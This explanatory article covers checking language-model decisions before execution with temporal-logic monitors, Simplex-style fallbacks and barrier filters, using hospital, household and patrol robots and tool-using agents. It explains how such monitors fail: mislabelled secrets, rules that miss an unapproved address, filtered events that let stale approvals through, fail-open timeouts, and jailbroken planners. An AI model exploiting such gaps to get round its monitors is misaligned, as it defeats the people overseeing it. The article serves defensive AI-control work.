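# Checking language-model control decisions before execution with temporal logic, barrier functions and rule monitors

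## How a decision is checked before it is executed

A language model can choose a robot's next move, a temperature setting in a chemical plant, or a call to a software tool that deletes a customer's record. A separate program between the model and the system it controls checks each decision before execution. It compares the proposed action with a specification, an explicit statement of what the system must or must not do, and allows the action only if it passes.

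The technique comes from two fields older than language models. In runtime verification, a branch of computer science, a program called a monitor reads the events of a running system and reports whether they violate a logical formula. In runtime assurance, a branch of control engineering, a simple trusted controller can take over from a complicated untrusted one.

Runtime verification and run time assurance both check a system while it runs instead of trying to prove its complicated part correct in advance. Model checking, the usual method for such proofs, needs a precise description of the system and examines every execution the system could have. Runtime verification examines only the current execution, so it also works on a black box, as Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart (2007) point out in *Runtime Verification for LTL and TLTL*. A large language model is a black box in this sense. According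 to *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021), verifying the checking component gets no harder as the main controller grows more complex, and engineers don't have to repeat the verification when they replace that controller.

### From observation to execution

Suppose a language model directs a delivery robot that carries medicines from a hospital's pharmacy to its wards. The model receives its task and an observation from cameras and door sensors, then proposes an action, such as "enter ward 3". Before the robot moves, a labelling step turns the sensor data and the proposed action into a few statements that are each true or false, such as "the robot is in the ward". The checking program compares these statements with the specification. The robot then carries out the action or a corrected version of it, or the program blocks the action and a different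 response is needed.

*One Monitor Does Not Fit All* (Ferrando, 2026) describes a monitoring framework for tool-using agents that separates two kinds of event. Some events only report activity. At others, the software holds the operation until the monitors return their verdicts. A monitor can prevent an operation only at this second kind of event. A verdict that arrives after dispatch can raise an alarm or start a repair, but the effect has already happened. With a monitor that returned its verdict immediately, the framework added only about 0.28 milliseconds to a guarded tool call on an Apple M3 Pro. A real monitor's computation time would add to this.

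The word "decision" covers rather different things, depending on where the check sits:

- A plan is a finite sequence of actions: fetch the medicine, take the lift, disinfect, enter ward 3.
- A single step is one of those actions. For a software agent it is usually a tool call.
- A trajectory is the path, with times, that the robot intends to follow over the next few seconds.
- A velocity command is a forward speed and a turning rate, which the controller renews many times a second.

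A check on the plan covers the order of all the actions ahead, but it relies on a prediction of what each action will do. A check on velocity commands uses the robot's measured position and can react to a nurse stepping out of a doorway, but it cannot determine whether the robot was supposed to disinfect first. Most existing work is closer to checking individual commands than whole plans. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 38 studies and found runtime monitoring the most mature way of enforcing rules on agents, with guarantees that cover only single steps or short horizons.

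Three kinds of check are used repeatedly. A temporal-logic monitor checks the order of events, and would stop the delivery robot from entering a ward before disinfection. A barrier-function filter works on measured quantities, such as the robot's position and speed. It calculates how near the robot is to a forbidden zone, like the space around a patient's bed, and changes the velocity command just enough to keep the robot out. A trigger rule specifies an event, a condition to test and a response. For example, if the robot is about to open the medicine cabinet and no nurse has confirmed the request, the robot must ask a nurse. Trigger rules are common in practice. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) describes the defences that ship with tool-using agents as mostly rule-based.

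### Traces, labels and temporal logic

A monitor checks a trace, which is the sequence of states and actions so far plus the proposed next action. The trace is written in atomic propositions, basic statements that are true or false at each step, rather than as raw camera images or tool outputs. Two are enough to begin with for the delivery robot: *ward*, which is true when the robot is in the ward, and *disinfected*, which is true when a disinfection cycle has just finished. Each step is represented by the set of propositions true at that step, so {} means that neither is true, and {*ward*} means that the robot is in the ward and no disinfection cycle has just finished.

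Labelling produces these sets, in simple cases by comparing numbers with thresholds. *Monitor-Based Runtime Assurance for Temporal Logic Specifications* (Abate, Feron and Coogan, 2019) uses a model car whose state consists of a position and a speed. The proposition *Tower* is true once the car has travelled 2.54 metres, and *Fast* is true from 2 metres per second upwards, so every possible state falls under one of four labels. Labelling a hospital corridor from camera images is much harder, and the monitor relies on the labels even when they are wrong. The source of a label also matters. In Ferrando's framework, the label for approval becomes true only when a trusted approval step completes, not when the model states that somebody has approved the action. By the same reasoning, *disinfected* should come from the disinfection station and never from the model's own report.

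Linear temporal logic (LTL) is a formal language for statements about such sequences. It has the ordinary connectives "not" (¬), "and" (∧), "or" (∨) and "if … then" (→), together with operators that refer to later steps:

| Formula | Reading | True at step *i* when |
|---|---|---|
| X φ | next | φ is true at step *i* + 1 |
| F φ | eventually | φ is true at step *i* or at some later step |
| G φ | always | φ is true at step *i* and at every later step |
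| φ U ψ | φ until ψ | ψ is true at some step *k* ≥ *i*, and φ is true at every step from *i* to *k* − 1 |
| φ W ψ | φ weak-until ψ | φ U ψ is true, or G φ is true |

Only the temporal operators X and U are basic. F φ abbreviates "true U φ", and G φ abbreviates ¬F ¬φ. A trace satisfies a formula when the formula is true at the trace's first step. Standard LTL assumes that traces never end.

The rule "do not enter the ward before disinfecting" becomes ¬*ward* W *disinfected*. The formula uses weak until (W) so that the robot may skip disinfection forever, as long as it stays out of the ward. Ordinary until would also require the robot to disinfect at some point, so a robot that only made kitchen deliveries and never disinfected would break the rule.

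Many people find such rules easier to write in terms of the past. Past-time LTL has operators such as "once" (O φ, meaning φ was true at some step up to now) and "historically" (H φ, meaning φ was true at every step up to now). *End-to-End AI Generated Runtime Verification from Natural Language Specification* (Cohen and Peled, 2024) includes past-time rules for robots, such as one requiring a robot to visit the repair station before entering sleep mode. The past-time version of the ward rule is G(*ward* → O *disinfected*), which means that whenever the robot is in the ward, a disinfection has happened. The two versions of the ward rule accept exactly the same traces, but the past-time version also makes the implementation obvious, since the program has to remember only one bit.

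### The ward rule as an automaton

Software can translate an LTL formula into a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of states that reads one label at a time and changes state accordingly. For the ward rule three states suffice:

| Current state | Neither is true | Only *ward* is true | *disinfected* is true |
|---|---|---|---|
| undecided (start) | undecided | violated | satisfied |
| violated | violated | violated | violated |
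| satisfied | satisfied | satisfied | satisfied |

Bauer and colleagues draw an automaton of the same shape for the rule that no thread may start before the program has finished initialising.

For example, a robot leaves the pharmacy and moves down the corridor. Both steps have the label {}, so the automaton stays in "undecided". The model then proposes to enter the ward. The labelling step assigns {*ward*} to this proposal, and the table gives "violated" as the next state. The program therefore refuses the action, and the robot stays in the corridor.

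In another run, the robot leaves the pharmacy with the label {}, then stops at the disinfection station. When the cycle finishes, the label is {*disinfected*} and the automaton moves to "satisfied". The model then proposes to enter the ward. The label is again {*ward*}, but this time the automaton stays in "satisfied" and the robot enters. The proposed action and its label are the same in both runs, so a check of the action alone could not treat them differently.

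The table also shows a weakness in the rule. Once the rule is satisfied, it stays satisfied, so one disinfection in the morning covers every ward visit for the rest of the day. A hospital that wants a new disinfection before each visit needs a different formula, such as one that resets the requirement whenever the robot leaves a ward.

If the automaton moves to "violated" when it reads a refused proposal, it can never leave that state, and the program will then reject everything the robot tries, including a trip to the disinfection station. Ferrando calls this fail-stop behaviour and notes that it is not evidence that the later requests are unsafe. The remedy is to record attempts separately from completed effects. The gate checks whether the effects completed so far, followed by the pending one, would still be acceptable. If not, it blocks the action, and the history of completed effects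 stays unchanged. A separate audit log records the attempt. Resetting the monitor after every refusal would be simpler but wrong in general, because a reset can also erase an approval or the withdrawal of one.

Automata for longer formulas are harder to build by hand, so Bauer and colleagues give a general procedure. It constructs one automaton for the formula and one for its negation, and marks every state from which an acceptable infinite continuation still exists. A finite trace has violated the formula if it leads to no marked state in the formula's automaton, and has permanently satisfied it if it leads to no marked state in the negation's automaton. The procedure then combines the two automata into one monitor and makes it as small as possible. In the worst case, the monitor's size grows doubly exponentially with the length of the formula, though monitors for short rules like the one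 above stay tiny. *Automata-less Monitoring via Trace-Checking* (Brunello, Geatti and colleagues, 2026) avoids the automaton for a large class of formulas by evaluating the formula directly on the trace, which takes time proportional to the length of the trace multiplied by the length of the formula.

### Safety, liveness and three verdicts

Under some rules, a monitor can never refuse a decision. Work on concurrent programs explains why by distinguishing safety properties from liveness properties. Informally, a safety property requires that some bad thing never happens, and a liveness property requires that some good thing eventually does. *Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985) formalizes both, treating a property as a set of infinite traces. It is a safety property if every trace outside the set has a finite prefix with no continuation in the set. It is a liveness property if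 every finite trace has some continuation in the set.

Later authors call a beginning that no continuation can repair a bad prefix. For the ward rule, {}, {}, {*ward*} is a bad prefix because the robot has entered without disinfecting, and no later behaviour changes that. A good prefix is a finite trace that satisfies the formula however it continues. The monitor described by Bauer and colleagues reports "violated" after a bad prefix, "satisfied" after a good prefix, and "undecided" otherwise. A gate refuses an action if the verdict is "violated" and allows it otherwise. Every violation of a safety property has a bad prefix, so a gate that blocks every action that would complete one ensures that the property is never violated.

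Alpern and Schneider also proved that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. For any property P, let S be the smallest safety property that contains P, and let L contain every trace that is in P or outside S. The traces in both S and L are exactly those in P. L is a liveness property because every finite trace has a continuation in L. If some finite trace had none, all its continuations would be in S but outside P, and removing them from S would leave a smaller safety property that still contained P.

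The formula ¬*ward* U *disinfected* splits into a safety part, ¬*ward* W *disinfected* (the robot doesn't enter the ward before disinfecting), and a liveness part, F *disinfected* (it eventually disinfects). Until (U) and weak-until (W) produce the same three-state monitor, because they differ only on the infinite trace in which the robot never disinfects and never enters the ward. A gate built from either formula therefore enforces the safety part but not the liveness part.

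For some formulas, the monitor can never reach a definite verdict. Suppose the hospital adds the rule that a door that is opened must eventually be closed, G(*opened* → F *closed*). No finite trace is bad, because the robot could still close an open door later, and none is good, because the robot could still leave the next door open. The verdict therefore stays "undecided" for as long as the monitor runs. Bauer and colleagues call a prefix ugly when no continuation can produce a definite verdict, and for this rule even the empty trace is ugly.

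A gate can still enforce the door rule when the agent tries to stop, because "task complete" is itself a decision that a program can hold and inspect. Alpern and Schneider treat a program that terminates as one that repeats its final state for ever, so a robot that stops with the door open produces an infinite trace in which nobody closes it. The finite-trace version of LTL, in which "eventually" means "before the end of the trace", gives the same result. Dantas and colleagues use this version for plans, since a plan is a finite sequence. If the agent submits a whole plan in advance, the checker can reject it before the robot moves when no step closes the door. If the agent decides one step at a time, the checker has to wait until the agent announces that it has finished.

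Adding a deadline turns a requirement that something eventually happen into a safety property. "Close the door within two steps of opening it" is G(*opened* → (*closed* ∨ X *closed* ∨ XX *closed*)). Any trace in which the door is opened but not closed within two steps is a bad prefix, so a monitor can block the action that would let the deadline pass. The survey *SoK* (2026) gives "a drift alarm fires within *k* steps" as a rule that past-time LTL can express, whereas a limit on the false-positive rate over a rolling window needs a richer language because plain LTL cannot do arithmetic. Deadlines in seconds need a timed logic such as signal temporal logic.

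When a rule measures time in steps, the result depends on which events count as steps. Ferrando tested a rule that required an approval to be at most six monitor steps old. If the configuration filters out some events before they reach the monitor, fewer steps are counted, and an approval that is too old can pass the check.

### The untrusted controller and its fallback

A robot can also break the deadline rule when the monitor correctly refuses every unacceptable action. Suppose the robot opens a door and drives one step away. When the deadline is one step off, the monitor refuses every action except closing the door, but the robot is no longer beside the door and cannot close it in one step. Refusing actions prevents a violation only while the robot can still take an acceptable one, and for a moving machine this has to be handled separately.

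Hobbs and colleagues distinguish the constraint set, which contains all states that do not break the rule now, from the safe set, which contains the states from which the controller can keep following the rule forever. Their example is a car two feet from a wall, travelling at 100 miles per hour. It is in the constraint set because it has not hit anything, but it is outside the safe set because no driver can prevent the crash. If the brakes can decelerate the car at a rate of at most *a*, and the wall is at distance *d*, the speed *v* must satisfy *v*² ≤ 2*ad* for the car to stop in time. A check has to keep the car inside the safe set, which means intervening before the rule is broken.

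The classic design for checking a decision before it is executed is the Simplex architecture, first developed to let engineers safely upgrade feedback control and radar systems without shutting them down. *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems* (Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi, 1995) illustrates the need with a factory line manager who did not want an improved process because the last attempt to change the control code had stopped production. The paper's solution was to keep a reliable controller in place while a new one ran. The two controllers have to meet the same requirements but need not produce the same outputs.

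*Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) illustrates the principle with sorting. Suppose engineers have proved that a slow sorting program is correct but cannot prove it for a fast one. They let the fast program rearrange the items, but not add, remove or change any, and then run a quick check that the list is in order. If the check fails or the fast program runs out of time, the slow program sorts the list. The output is therefore correct whatever the fast program does. A control command is harder to check than a sorted list because there may be no way to tell whether it is the right command. The Simplex monitor therefore checks whether the simple controller could still recover from the state the command would produce. It rejects a command that might lead outside the set of recoverable states and accepts any other, even though it may not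 be the right one. Sha cites the Boeing 777, whose sophisticated flight controller should stay within the envelope of a secondary controller derived from the older 747.

Systems of this type belong to a broader class called runtime assurance. Hobbs and colleagues describe a main controller that issues a desired command and an assurance mechanism that turns it into the actual command. A Simplex system does this by switching entirely to the fallback. A barrier-type safety filter instead finds the permitted command closest to the desired one, which gives smoother behaviour but requires more computation.

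One such system, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, saved an F-16 student pilot's life in May 2016. The student passed out in a tight turn, and the aircraft fell from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. The system rolled the wings level, pulled up, and recovered the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground. Its designers had ranked "do no harm" and "do not interfere" above "prevent collisions". This order makes sense if, as one pilot told researchers, a single false activation would probably lead pilots to switch the system off.

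Abate and colleagues combine the Simplex idea with temporal logic. They pair the physical state with the state of the LTL automaton, and define a region of these pairs from which the fallback can satisfy the rule forever. At every time step, the mechanism gets the next several inputs from the untrusted controller and simulates them. If the simulated run returns to the region without the automaton reaching "violated", the system applies the first input and stores the rest. Otherwise, it applies the inputs stored at the previous step, which are known to lead back to the region, and then switches to the fallback. The untrusted controller can therefore leave the region as long as it has already supplied inputs that lead back. They prove that the full trace satisfies the safety property if the system starts inside the region.

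In a demonstration of the method, a person drove the model car under the rule that it must be moving at more than 2 metres per second when it passes a toy clock tower. The driver began with acceptable commands and then switched to one that could have taken the car past the tower too slowly. The method then replaced the driver's commands with the stored inputs, and the car passed the tower fast enough. This was a single demonstration rather than a statistical test.

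Abate and colleagues make a small slip in writing the specification as ¬*Tower* U (*Tower* ∧ *Fast*) and classing it as a safety property. Strictly, it is not a safety property, because a car that parks short of the tower forever violates it without producing a bad prefix. Their fallback does this when it brakes the car to a stop short of the tower. The mechanism enforces the weak-until version of the specification. They exclude liveness properties on purpose, because guaranteeing that a machine eventually reaches a goal amounts to designing its whole controller, which runtime assurance is meant to avoid.

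More recent work relaxes or extends the Simplex scheme. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) replaces the advance proof of the fallback with checks at run time, so even a neural network can serve as the fallback. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) applies the design to deep-learning controllers, but engineers have to work out the switching rule separately for each system. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) extends the design from control to perception.

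### The conditional form of the guarantee

All guarantees of this type are conditional. The specified violation does not occur if the specification, the labels, the model of the system and the fallback are all right. The "model of the system" is the engineers' description of how the robot or software responds to an action, not the language model. The guarantee requires no assumptions about the language model.

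For tool calls, Ferrando proves that the history of actions never becomes unacceptable if four conditions hold. Every effect must pass through a point where the software can hold it. Checks and effects must happen one at a time, so that the gate checks each pending action against the true history. The gate must reject every action that would make the history unacceptable. A rejection, or a failure of the gate itself, must stop the action. The proof is by induction. The empty history is acceptable, a blocked action leaves the history unchanged, and a released action has passed the check. The proof no longer applies if even one tool call bypasses the gate, or if a setting lets actions through when the monitor times out.

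Ferrando's experiments show how checks can fail when the specification or the labels are inadequate. He ran scripted sequences with 34 tool decisions, six of them unsafe, in a workflow where an agent resolves a computer incident and sends out a report. A temporal monitor alone let two unsafe actions through. One sent the report to an unapproved address, which the temporal rule did not cover. The other sent a report containing a secret that the labelling step had marked as harmless. A second monitor that checked the report's text and destination caught both, and together the two monitors blocked all six unsafe actions and none of the 28 safe ones. In a separate test, Ferrando removed the information about which incident an approval belonged to, and the gate then accepted an approval for one incident as permission to report on another. The sequences were short and he wrote them for the tests,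 so the counts are illustrative and do not estimate how often such failures occur in practice.

Errors in the model of the system matter most for physical machines. Hobbs and colleagues state that guarantees derived from a model are invalid when the real system deviates significantly from it. The usual defence is to assume a bounded disturbance, such as drag or wheel slip, and to require that the system can recover from every state it could reach under that disturbance. Abate and colleagues prove their theorem in this stronger form. The guarantee still holds only while the disturbance stays within the assumed bound, which wheel slip in a wet corridor may exceed.

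Software agents and robots differ most in the fallback they need. For a software agent, refusing a tool call is often enough, because the refused call has no effect. A moving robot keeps moving after a refusal, so the fallback has to steer or stop it, and the fallback can fail too. The designers of the F-16 system had to ensure that a fault in the navigation unit could not make the aircraft roll upside down and pull towards the ground, and they required the system to stay inactive whenever a subsystem it relied on had failed.

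## A household robot held to human-approved temporal rules

The hospital's monitor received the ward rule as a formula. In a home, someone has to derive the formulas from what the residents want, and few residents know LTL. *Plug in the Safety Chip* (Yang, Raman and colleagues, 2023) describes an early system that does this for a robot directed by a language model. A person states the rules in English, a language model translates them into LTL, and an expert checks the formulas. Software then converts the approved formulas into an automaton, which checks every action the robot's language model proposes.

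### From an English sentence to a refused action

One rule is "Don't pick up pie before putting fish in fridge". The translation follows the design of Lang2LTL, an earlier translator. A language model first lists the phrases that refer to objects or places, here "pie", "fish" and "fridge". A program matches each phrase to the most similar name in a fixed list of known objects, so "fish" becomes *salmon*. The model then translates the sentence with letters in place of the objects, so it only has to recognise the sentence pattern, whatever the house contains. For example, "Don't pick up A before putting B in C" becomes ¬*is_grabbed(A)* U *is_in(B, C)*. Finally, the program puts the object names back.

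The finished formula in the paper is ¬*is_grabbed(pie)* U *is_in(salmon, freezer)*. The English rule has "fridge" where the formula has *freezer*, the kind of mismatch the expert has to notice. In a kitchen with both, a robot could follow the English rule by putting the salmon in the fridge, and the monitor would still block it from picking up the pie.

Safety Chip translates each constraint into its own formula and joins the formulas with "and", so one automaton covers them all. Before each action, the monitor updates the truth values of the propositions and advances the automaton. It accepts the action if the automaton can still reach an accepting state. When the robot's model signals that it has finished, the automaton must already be in an accepting state.

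Until and weak until give the same verdicts while the robot is working, but they can differ in the check at the end. The pie formula uses until, so the robot cannot finish before the salmon is in the freezer, even if it never goes near the pie. With weak until, a robot that stayed away from the pie could finish without putting the salmon in the freezer. The sample translations in the paper's appendix use weak until for rules of this kind.

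A single automaton also exposes conflicts between rules. For example, one rule might require the robot to visit the balcony sometime after it waters the plants, while another forbids it from visiting the balcony once it has watered them. Neither rule forbids watering the plants, but the robot could not satisfy both rules after doing so, so the monitor blocks the watering.

When the monitor refuses an action, Safety Chip adds the reason to the prompt of the robot's model, which Yang and colleagues call reprompting. Without this change to its prompt, the model would probably propose the same action or a similar one. The automaton decides whether the action breaks a rule, and a separate language-model call writes a short explanation from the constraints in English, the refused action and the change in truth values. A bad explanation can waste an attempt, but it cannot get a forbidden action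 past the monitor, because the automaton checks the next proposal too.

In one example, the task is to go to the toilet, and the model proposes walking to the bathroom. The monitor rejects this because the robot has to enter the living room first. The model then proposes the living room, which the monitor also rejects because another rule requires the robot to enter the bedroom before the living room. On the third attempt, the model plans a route through the bedroom, living room and bathroom to the toilet, and the robot can carry out the whole plan.

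### Tests in a simulated house and on a robot

Yang and colleagues tested the system in VirtualHome, a household simulator, using GPT-4 as the language model throughout. They gave it 20 tasks, such as putting salmon in the fridge, with one to five constraints each. One set of constraints concerned only visits to four rooms, such as their order or how many times the robot could enter a room. The other also covered objects, for example whether the robot had closed the fridge after opening it. In the table, the success rate is the share of runs that reached the goal, and the safety rate is the share that never broke a constraint.

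| Agent | Success, rooms | Safety, rooms | Success, objects | Safety, objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 without the constraints | 90% | 38% | 94% | 30% |
| Constraints in the prompt | 100% | 56% | 100% | 56% |
| Constraints in the prompt, reworded by experts | 100% | 54% | 96% | 62% |
| Safety Chip, unverified formulas | 76% | 84% | 88% | 94% |
| Safety Chip, expert-verified formulas | 98% | 100% | 98% | 100% |

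With the original constraints in its prompt, GPT-4 finished every task but broke a rule in 44% of runs. Its safe success rate, the share of tasks completed correctly and without a violation, was 56%. It made little difference when experts reworded the constraints more clearly, so ambiguous English was not the main cause of the violations.

The 100% safety rate is partly a result of the experiment's design, because the simulator supplied the truth value of every proposition and the automaton that blocked actions also defined what counted as a violation. The 98% success rate is more informative, because it shows that GPT-4 could nearly always find another way to do the task after an action was blocked. This was fairly easy, since every prompt included a worked example with the correct action sequence for the same task, and every task could be completed without violating its constraints.

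Without expert verification, success in the room tests fell to 76%, because some mistranslated rules let violations through and others blocked steps the robot needed.

The team then tested the system on Spot, a four-legged robot from Boston Dynamics, using two tasks with up to ten constraints each in a room with 23 objects and landmarks. Safety Chip kept to the constraints in 100% of runs and completed the task in 98%. An agent with the constraints in its prompt also completed the task in 98% of runs, but kept to the constraints in 34%. Code as Policies, a method in which the language model writes a Python program for the whole task, kept to the constraints in 55% of runs and completed the task in 53%. The gap was wider with more than five constraints, when Code as Policies completed 40% of runs without a violation and the prompt-only agent completed none.

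In three more tests, the constraints contradicted the task. Safety Chip aborted the task without breaking a rule, while the other two agents tried to finish it anyway.

For the robot tests, Yang and colleagues assumed that the expert-checked formulas had no translation errors and that nothing failed mechanically. Their method also assumes that the system always knows whether each proposition is true and what each action will do. The guarantee would no longer hold if a camera registered a closed fridge as open. Two tasks, each run twice, are too few to estimate how often such failures would happen in a real home.

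### Duties that come due when the robot stops

The paper's appendix records a complete run in which the robot has to deliver a book to a bookshelf under ten constraints. The model first proposed walking to the bedside table to get the book. The monitor blocked this because the robot had to visit the bookshelf first. It also blocked the robot from picking up the book until the coffee machine was on. Each of these rules forbids an action until a condition is met, so the monitor could catch the violation at the step that would have caused it.

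Other rules in the run required the robot to do something later. One required it to visit the statue at some point after being in the hallway. In LTL this is G(*hallway* → F *statue*), a liveness property like the hospital's door rule. The monitor could enforce such rules only when the robot tried to stop. After the robot had put the book on the shelf, the model signalled that it was done, but the monitor blocked the stop because the robot still had to visit the television and put the mail on the office table. The robot did both and tried to stop again, but the monitor blocked it because it still had to visit the statue. After visiting the statue, the robot could stop.

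The end check works only if the robot can still complete the tasks its rules require. The monitor checks for a path to an accepting state in the automaton, which contains no information about the house. If somebody locks the room with the statue, that path still exists and the monitor keeps accepting actions. If the battery runs out before the tasks are done, the robot never announces that it has finished, so the monitor has no announcement to refuse.

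### Errors in reading and writing formulas

Yang and colleagues require the person who approves the formulas to know LTL. They argue that checking a formula is easier than writing one, even for experts, and cite *Little Tricky Logic* (Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues, 2022), which surveyed students and researchers. All 29 researchers had used or studied LTL, and 22 worked at least partly in formal methods. They got 28% of answers wrong when translating English into LTL and 15% wrong when explaining a formula in English. For students, the error rates were 47% and about 23%.

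The most common mistake in writing formulas was leaving out "always". For example, the book-delivery run has the constraint "never pick up phone", which in LTL is G ¬*is_grabbed(phone)*. Without the G ("always"), the formula applies only to the first step, so a monitor would report "satisfied" after that step and let the robot pick up the phone later. When reading formulas, many students and two of the researchers confused until with weak until. That difference determines whether the robot may leave the salmon where it is.

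The 15% does not estimate how many bad formulas an approver would miss. An approver compares a formula with an English sentence rather than explaining the formula from scratch, and Greenman and colleagues chose questions that earlier students had gotten wrong. But their formulas were short, whereas Safety Chip's formula for "you can visit hallway at most three times" contains ten temporal operators, in a notation that puts each operator before its arguments.

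Yang and colleagues' translation prompt, which shows 21 sample translations to GPT-4, also contains a mistake. The sample formula for "you can't go to B if you haven't picked up A" is ¬*is_grabbed(A)* W *agent_at(B)*, which forbids picking up A before reaching B, the reverse of the intended order. The next sample, "pick up A before going to B", has the correct order.

### How often models get the meaning right

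A formula can be valid LTL and still mean something other than the English sentence. Software can check validity, but only someone who knows the intended meaning can check that the formula matches it. In *NeuroNL2LTL*, Quansah and Bonnah (2026) trained a small translation model on requirements from thirteen fields, including robotics and medical devices. Of its formulas, 93.7% were valid, but only 27.8% were logically equivalent to the reference formula. Their system also rejected contradictions and formulas that are true on every trace, but these automatic filters missed 71.6% of the errors. In a sample of the missed errors, the most common problem was an operator applied to the wrong part of the formula, followed by confusion between operators such as until and weak until.

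Quansah and Bonnah ran the same test on GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and the best got 15.4% right. These models are old, so their scores are a poor guide to what current ones can do. *LTLGuard* (2026) reports a similar gap for Mistral-7B, which is also an older model, and a small one. With grammar constraints and relevant examples, the model's share of valid formulas rose from 10% to 92.8%, but the share with the correct meaning rose only from 7.1% to about 40%.

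Dantas and colleagues call specification the bottleneck for safe agents and cite a rate of 24.8% to 34.2% for translations with the correct meaning. Those figures come from *Planetarium* (Zuo, Piedrahita Velez and colleagues, 2024), which tested translation into the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL), not LTL. PDDL describes the starting state and goal of a planning problem. GPT-4o produced a parseable problem in 96.1% of cases and a solvable one in 94.4%, but the right one in only 24.8%. A fine-tuned version of Gemma 2 27B reached 34.2%. Both models date from 2024. Many of the errors came from adding object types that the given domain did not use, which has little to do with understanding the task.

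Newer models do much better on LTL. In *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic*, Newcomb and Ochoa (2026) had models translate 15 requirements from real software documents and judged the results by hand. GPT 5.2 was right on the first try 83% of the time, Gemini 3 Pro 81% and Claude Opus 4.5 75%. Fifteen requirements are too few to rank the models, and newer releases have since replaced these models too, but the kinds of error are still useful to know.

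The hardest requirement allowed a manual override except when either of two conditions held, and the six models in the study translated it correctly in only 17% of attempts. A typical wrong formula meant "whenever automatic mode is on and neither condition holds, the override is permitted". This formula does not forbid the override when one of the conditions holds, so a monitor built from it would never block an override. Another requirement let only the person who started a call talk, while everyone else could only listen. The models often translated one half and left out the other.

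A formula with the right operators can still refer to the wrong objects. *GinSign* (2025) tested Lang2LTL, whose design Safety Chip adopted, in three settings. Lang2LTL got the temporal structure right every time, but when each proposition also had to refer to the right thing, its accuracy fell to 73.6% for traffic lights, 59.0% for search and rescue, and 38.8% for a warehouse. These percentages do not apply directly to Safety Chip, which uses different models and prompts, but the fridge that became a freezer is an error of this kind.

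The scores from these tests are not directly comparable. Quansah and Bonnah required exact equivalence to a single reference formula, while Newcomb and Ochoa accepted any formula that captured the requirement. The requirements also differ in difficulty.

### Checking the translation before the robot uses it

One way to catch bad formulas is to compare them with existing LTL rules. *Automatic Generation of Safety-compliant Linear Temporal Logic via Large Language Model* (Li, Tian and Zhong, 2025) uses a language-inclusion check to test whether every trace that satisfies a new formula also satisfies the existing rule. If a trace violates the rule, the check returns it as a counterexample. One language model explains the counterexample, another revises the formula, and the loop repeats for up to 25 rounds.

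The researchers tested the system on 50 driving instructions with a version of GPT-4, now an old model. The check rejected 98% of the first translations. The system produced a final formula for only 36 of the 50 instructions, and none of these formulas violated the existing rule. Some of the other instructions failed because the tools crashed or because no compliant formula existed. The researchers themselves judged the final formulas to be 88% consistent with the original instructions.

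Inclusion shows that the new formula is at least as strict as the existing rule, but not that it means what the user asked for. A contradiction would pass, because no trace satisfies it and so no counterexample exists. In the paper's worked example, the instruction to drive straight for 200 metres becomes "eventually go straight for 200 metres, or never do so". Every possible trip satisfies this formula, so it does not enforce the instruction. The check also depends on the existing rule being right.

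A system can also ask the user about unclear requirements. *ClarifySTL* (Fang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) translates requirements into signal temporal logic (STL), which adds measured quantities and time limits to temporal logic. Before translating, it looks for missing details and ambiguous sentences and asks the user about them. It detected these problems with an average accuracy of 90.9%, and human evaluators found that it clarified 93.8% of the defective requirements.

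In their example, a user writes that if signal *x*₁ exceeds 0.2 between 10 and 150 seconds, signal *x*₂ will decrease for the next 30 seconds. The system asks by how much, and the user answers 0.5. It then asks when the 30 seconds begin, and the user answers the first time *x*₁ exceeds 0.2. The final formula is F[10,150](*x*₁ > 0.2) → G[0,30](*x*₂ < 0.5), where the brackets give time intervals in seconds. This formula matches neither answer, because it requires *x*₂ to be below 0.5 rather than to fall by 0.5, and it starts the 30 seconds at time zero. The questions made the English precise, but the translation into logic introduced these errors.

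In *Feedback Makes Perfect* (Ye and Yin, 2026), the user checks each request after the system has translated it into STL. The system turns the formula back into English, so the user never has to read the formula itself, and the user accepts the English version or says what is wrong. For example, a user asks for a projector room's blackout blind to stay closed for the next five minutes. The first formula is F[0,300] *blind_closed*, which the system restates as "the blind is closed at some point within the next 300 seconds". The user replies that the blind must stay closed throughout, and the system replaces F with G.

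These corrections raised the accuracy of strong models on 500 expert-written requirements from about 89% to between 98.0% and 99.2%. Most of the gain disappeared when the models were only told to try again, so the content of the corrections mattered. Very weak models could not use the corrections, and one with half a billion parameters improved only from 6.8% to 7.8%. The method depends on the restatement being faithful to the formula, and experts judged that it was in 99.5% of cases. Ye and Yin point out that a user's acceptance still does not prove the formula is right.

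This would let residents approve their household robot's rules themselves, which Yang and colleagues left to future work. The remaining errors still add up over many rules. If each translation has an 83% chance of being right and errors are independent, the chance that all ten rules in a set like Spot's are right is about 16%. At 99.2% per rule, it is about 92%.

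## A mobile robot whose rules are written by a second language model

An expert can check a list of formulas for a house whose rooms and furniture stay the same. A robot that patrols office buildings needs different formulas in each building, because they depend on where the people, exits and hazards are, and people move while the robot is working. *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots* (Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues, 2025) therefore uses a language model to write the formulas. An engineer gives the system, RoboGuard, a few general rules such as "do not harm anyone". The model turns these into LTL formulas for the robot's current surroundings, and an automaton checks each plan against them without a person approving the formulas first.

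RoboGuard works alongside a planner, a language model that turns the user's request into a list of commands for a wheeled robot. A separate model writes the rules without receiving the request, as a defence against jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a language model to do things it was trained to refuse. A user may get the planner to propose a harmful plan, but has no direct way to get the rule-writing model to allow it. In the experiments both models were GPT-4o, which is now old.

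### Turning a map into formulas

The rule-writing model receives the general rules, a list of the robot's commands and a map. The main experiments used three rules: respect people's privacy, do not physically harm anyone, and stay away from hazardous areas. The map is a graph that the robot builds from its camera and laser scanner. Its nodes are regions the robot can drive to and objects it has recognised, including people. Its edges show which regions connect and which region the robot can reach each object from. The model receives this graph as text, works through the rules step by step, and writes formulas, each with a short justification. Software then joins the formulas with "and".

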